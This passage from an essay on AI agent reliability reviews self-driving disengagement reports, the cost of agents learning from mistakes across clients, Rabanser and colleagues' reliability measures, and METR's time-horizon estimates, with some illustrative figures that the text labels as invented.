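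The closest real data come from self-driving cars. California requires companies to report disengagements, when a test car leaves self-driving mode, often because the person at the wheel takes over. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them, from December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
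| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove much further than the others. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, at a pace that would cut Cruise's rate by 58% in a year and Pony AI's by 83%. The changes for Waymo and Zoox could easily be due to chance.

These trends are per month, not per mile, so we can't use them to determine which power of *T* fits best. They were also poor predictors of which company would succeed. Waymo showed no clear improvement but opened a driverless service to the public within a year, while Cruise was improving quickly but eventually lost its driverless permits after a serious accident. A cautious test driver can cause many disengagements without a crash, and Pan and colleagues point out that the count misses dangerous driving when nobody takes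 over.

### What the mistakes cost in total

For a company that sells agents to many clients, the total cost of learning is

failures per site × sites that must learn separately × cost per failure

where a site is a workplace whose lessons nobody shares with the others.

With *k* at 0.1 and a target of one failure in 10,000, the agent makes 50 mistakes before reaching that target. At $285 each, they cost $14,250. If 1,000 clients each went through this separately, the total would be $14.25 million. Most would never finish, because a client with 2,500 bookings a year would need 100 years to reach the required 250,000 bookings. If the clients shared every lesson, they would reach that number together in about five weeks.

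But some lessons are useful to only one client. Take the earlier example of 40 mistakes at each of 1,000 clients, or 40,000 in all. Suppose 36 of the 40 are about airlines and websites, which are the same for every client, and four are about the client's own habits. Sharing lessons between clients cuts the total to 36 + 4 × 1,000 = 4,036 mistakes, and the cost from $11.4 million to about $1.15 million. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are about individual clients' habits, so better sharing can't reduce the total much further.

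Asking questions can reduce the number of local mistakes. If the agent at each client replaced three of its four local mistakes with $5 questions, 1,036 mistakes would remain and the total cost would be about $310,000, or $310 per client, which is barely more than the cost of one wasted ticket. These figures are invented, but they suggest that practice before release is best used for the common lessons, which the developer has to teach only once. For local habits, it makes more sense to improve how the agent asks, reads and takes notes.

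The last term in the formula can matter more than the other two. Even several thousand mistakes might be acceptable if a person approves each booking before payment, but 50 would be far too many in driving, where a single failure could kill someone.

### Reliability over two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues have made the most detailed measurement of how agents' reliability has changed. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Besides τ-bench, the models attempted 165 GAIA tasks. The researchers used 12 measures, in four groups:

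| Group | What the measures compare | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Results, choice of actions, order of actions and cost over repeated runs | Results still vary for all models |
| Robustness (3) | Success with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded requests | Nearly perfect for many models, except with reworded requests |
| Predictability (3) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Better estimates of average success, mixed results on individual tasks |
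| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in the newest models |

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that reliability rose by only "five or ten percentage points" while accuracy rose sharply. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent works with a fixed set of tools, and very little on GAIA.

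Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, which matters if one of the actions is making a payment.

An overall reliability score can't show that agents are on the slow curve, because it doesn't measure how often they fail. A model that always failed would get full marks for consistency of results. The tests are also too small to detect the failure rates that matter for unattended work. Each model made 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench, so by the rule of three, even a perfect record would show only that its failure rate was below about 2.3%. On GAIA, with 825 runs, the figure would be about 0.4%. The runs repeat the same tasks, so they are even weaker evidence of how often a model would fail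 on new ones.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate it, they need a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and a fixed set of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they didn't measure a failure rate because a general-purpose agent could face any website and any request, so it has none of these. A travel company, however, can define a failed booking and knows what its customers usually ask for, so it could measure its own agent's failure rate without waiting for a general theory.

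### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more optimistic picture. METR fits a curve to each model's results on more than a hundred software tasks, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It reports two time horizons for each model, the task lengths at which the curve predicts success 50% and 80% of the time.

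Time horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's earlier o3, they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore grew by 49% between the two models and the 80% horizon by 25%. But this is a single comparison, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends overall. It expects the same of horizons at higher success rates.

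METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. But its two figures for GPT-5 allow a rough extrapolation. On METR's curve, the odds of failure are proportional to a power of the task's length, and the two figures put that power at about 0.81. The 99% horizon would then be about 29 seconds. On software tasks that take a person ten minutes, about as long as a booking, GPT-5 would fail 11% of the time.

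If the curve has the same shape for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours, the failure rate on ten-minute tasks would be about 3%. This would be rapid progress, since the 12-hour figure dates from March 2026, about seven months after METR's figure for GPT-5, though its uncertainty is large. To reach one failure in 1,000 on ten-minute tasks, the 50% horizon would have to be about 800 hours, or six more doublings. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its current tasks couldn't confirm a horizon that long.

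METR's results also show that failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. However, these tasks are tidier than most office work. METR designs them so that a newcomer can understand them and a program can check the results. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

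If GPT-5's curve holds for later models, each doubling of the 50% horizon cuts the odds of failure on a given task by about 43%. On the square-root curve, an agent has to roughly triple the number of tasks it has done to get the same reduction. METR's trend therefore looks better than that slow case and the Princeton scores look closer to it, but neither resembles a learner that needs only 19 mistakes.

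But both studies compare different models over time, not one agent as it gains experience. Each model starts every task without any memory of its earlier attempts, so it can't learn from them. An agent's scores on these tests therefore don't show how many corrections it would need to learn a client's habits, such as which hotel chain to book. The newer models may have improved because of more computing power, better practice environments or corrections from real use, and the companies don't publish enough to separate these causes.
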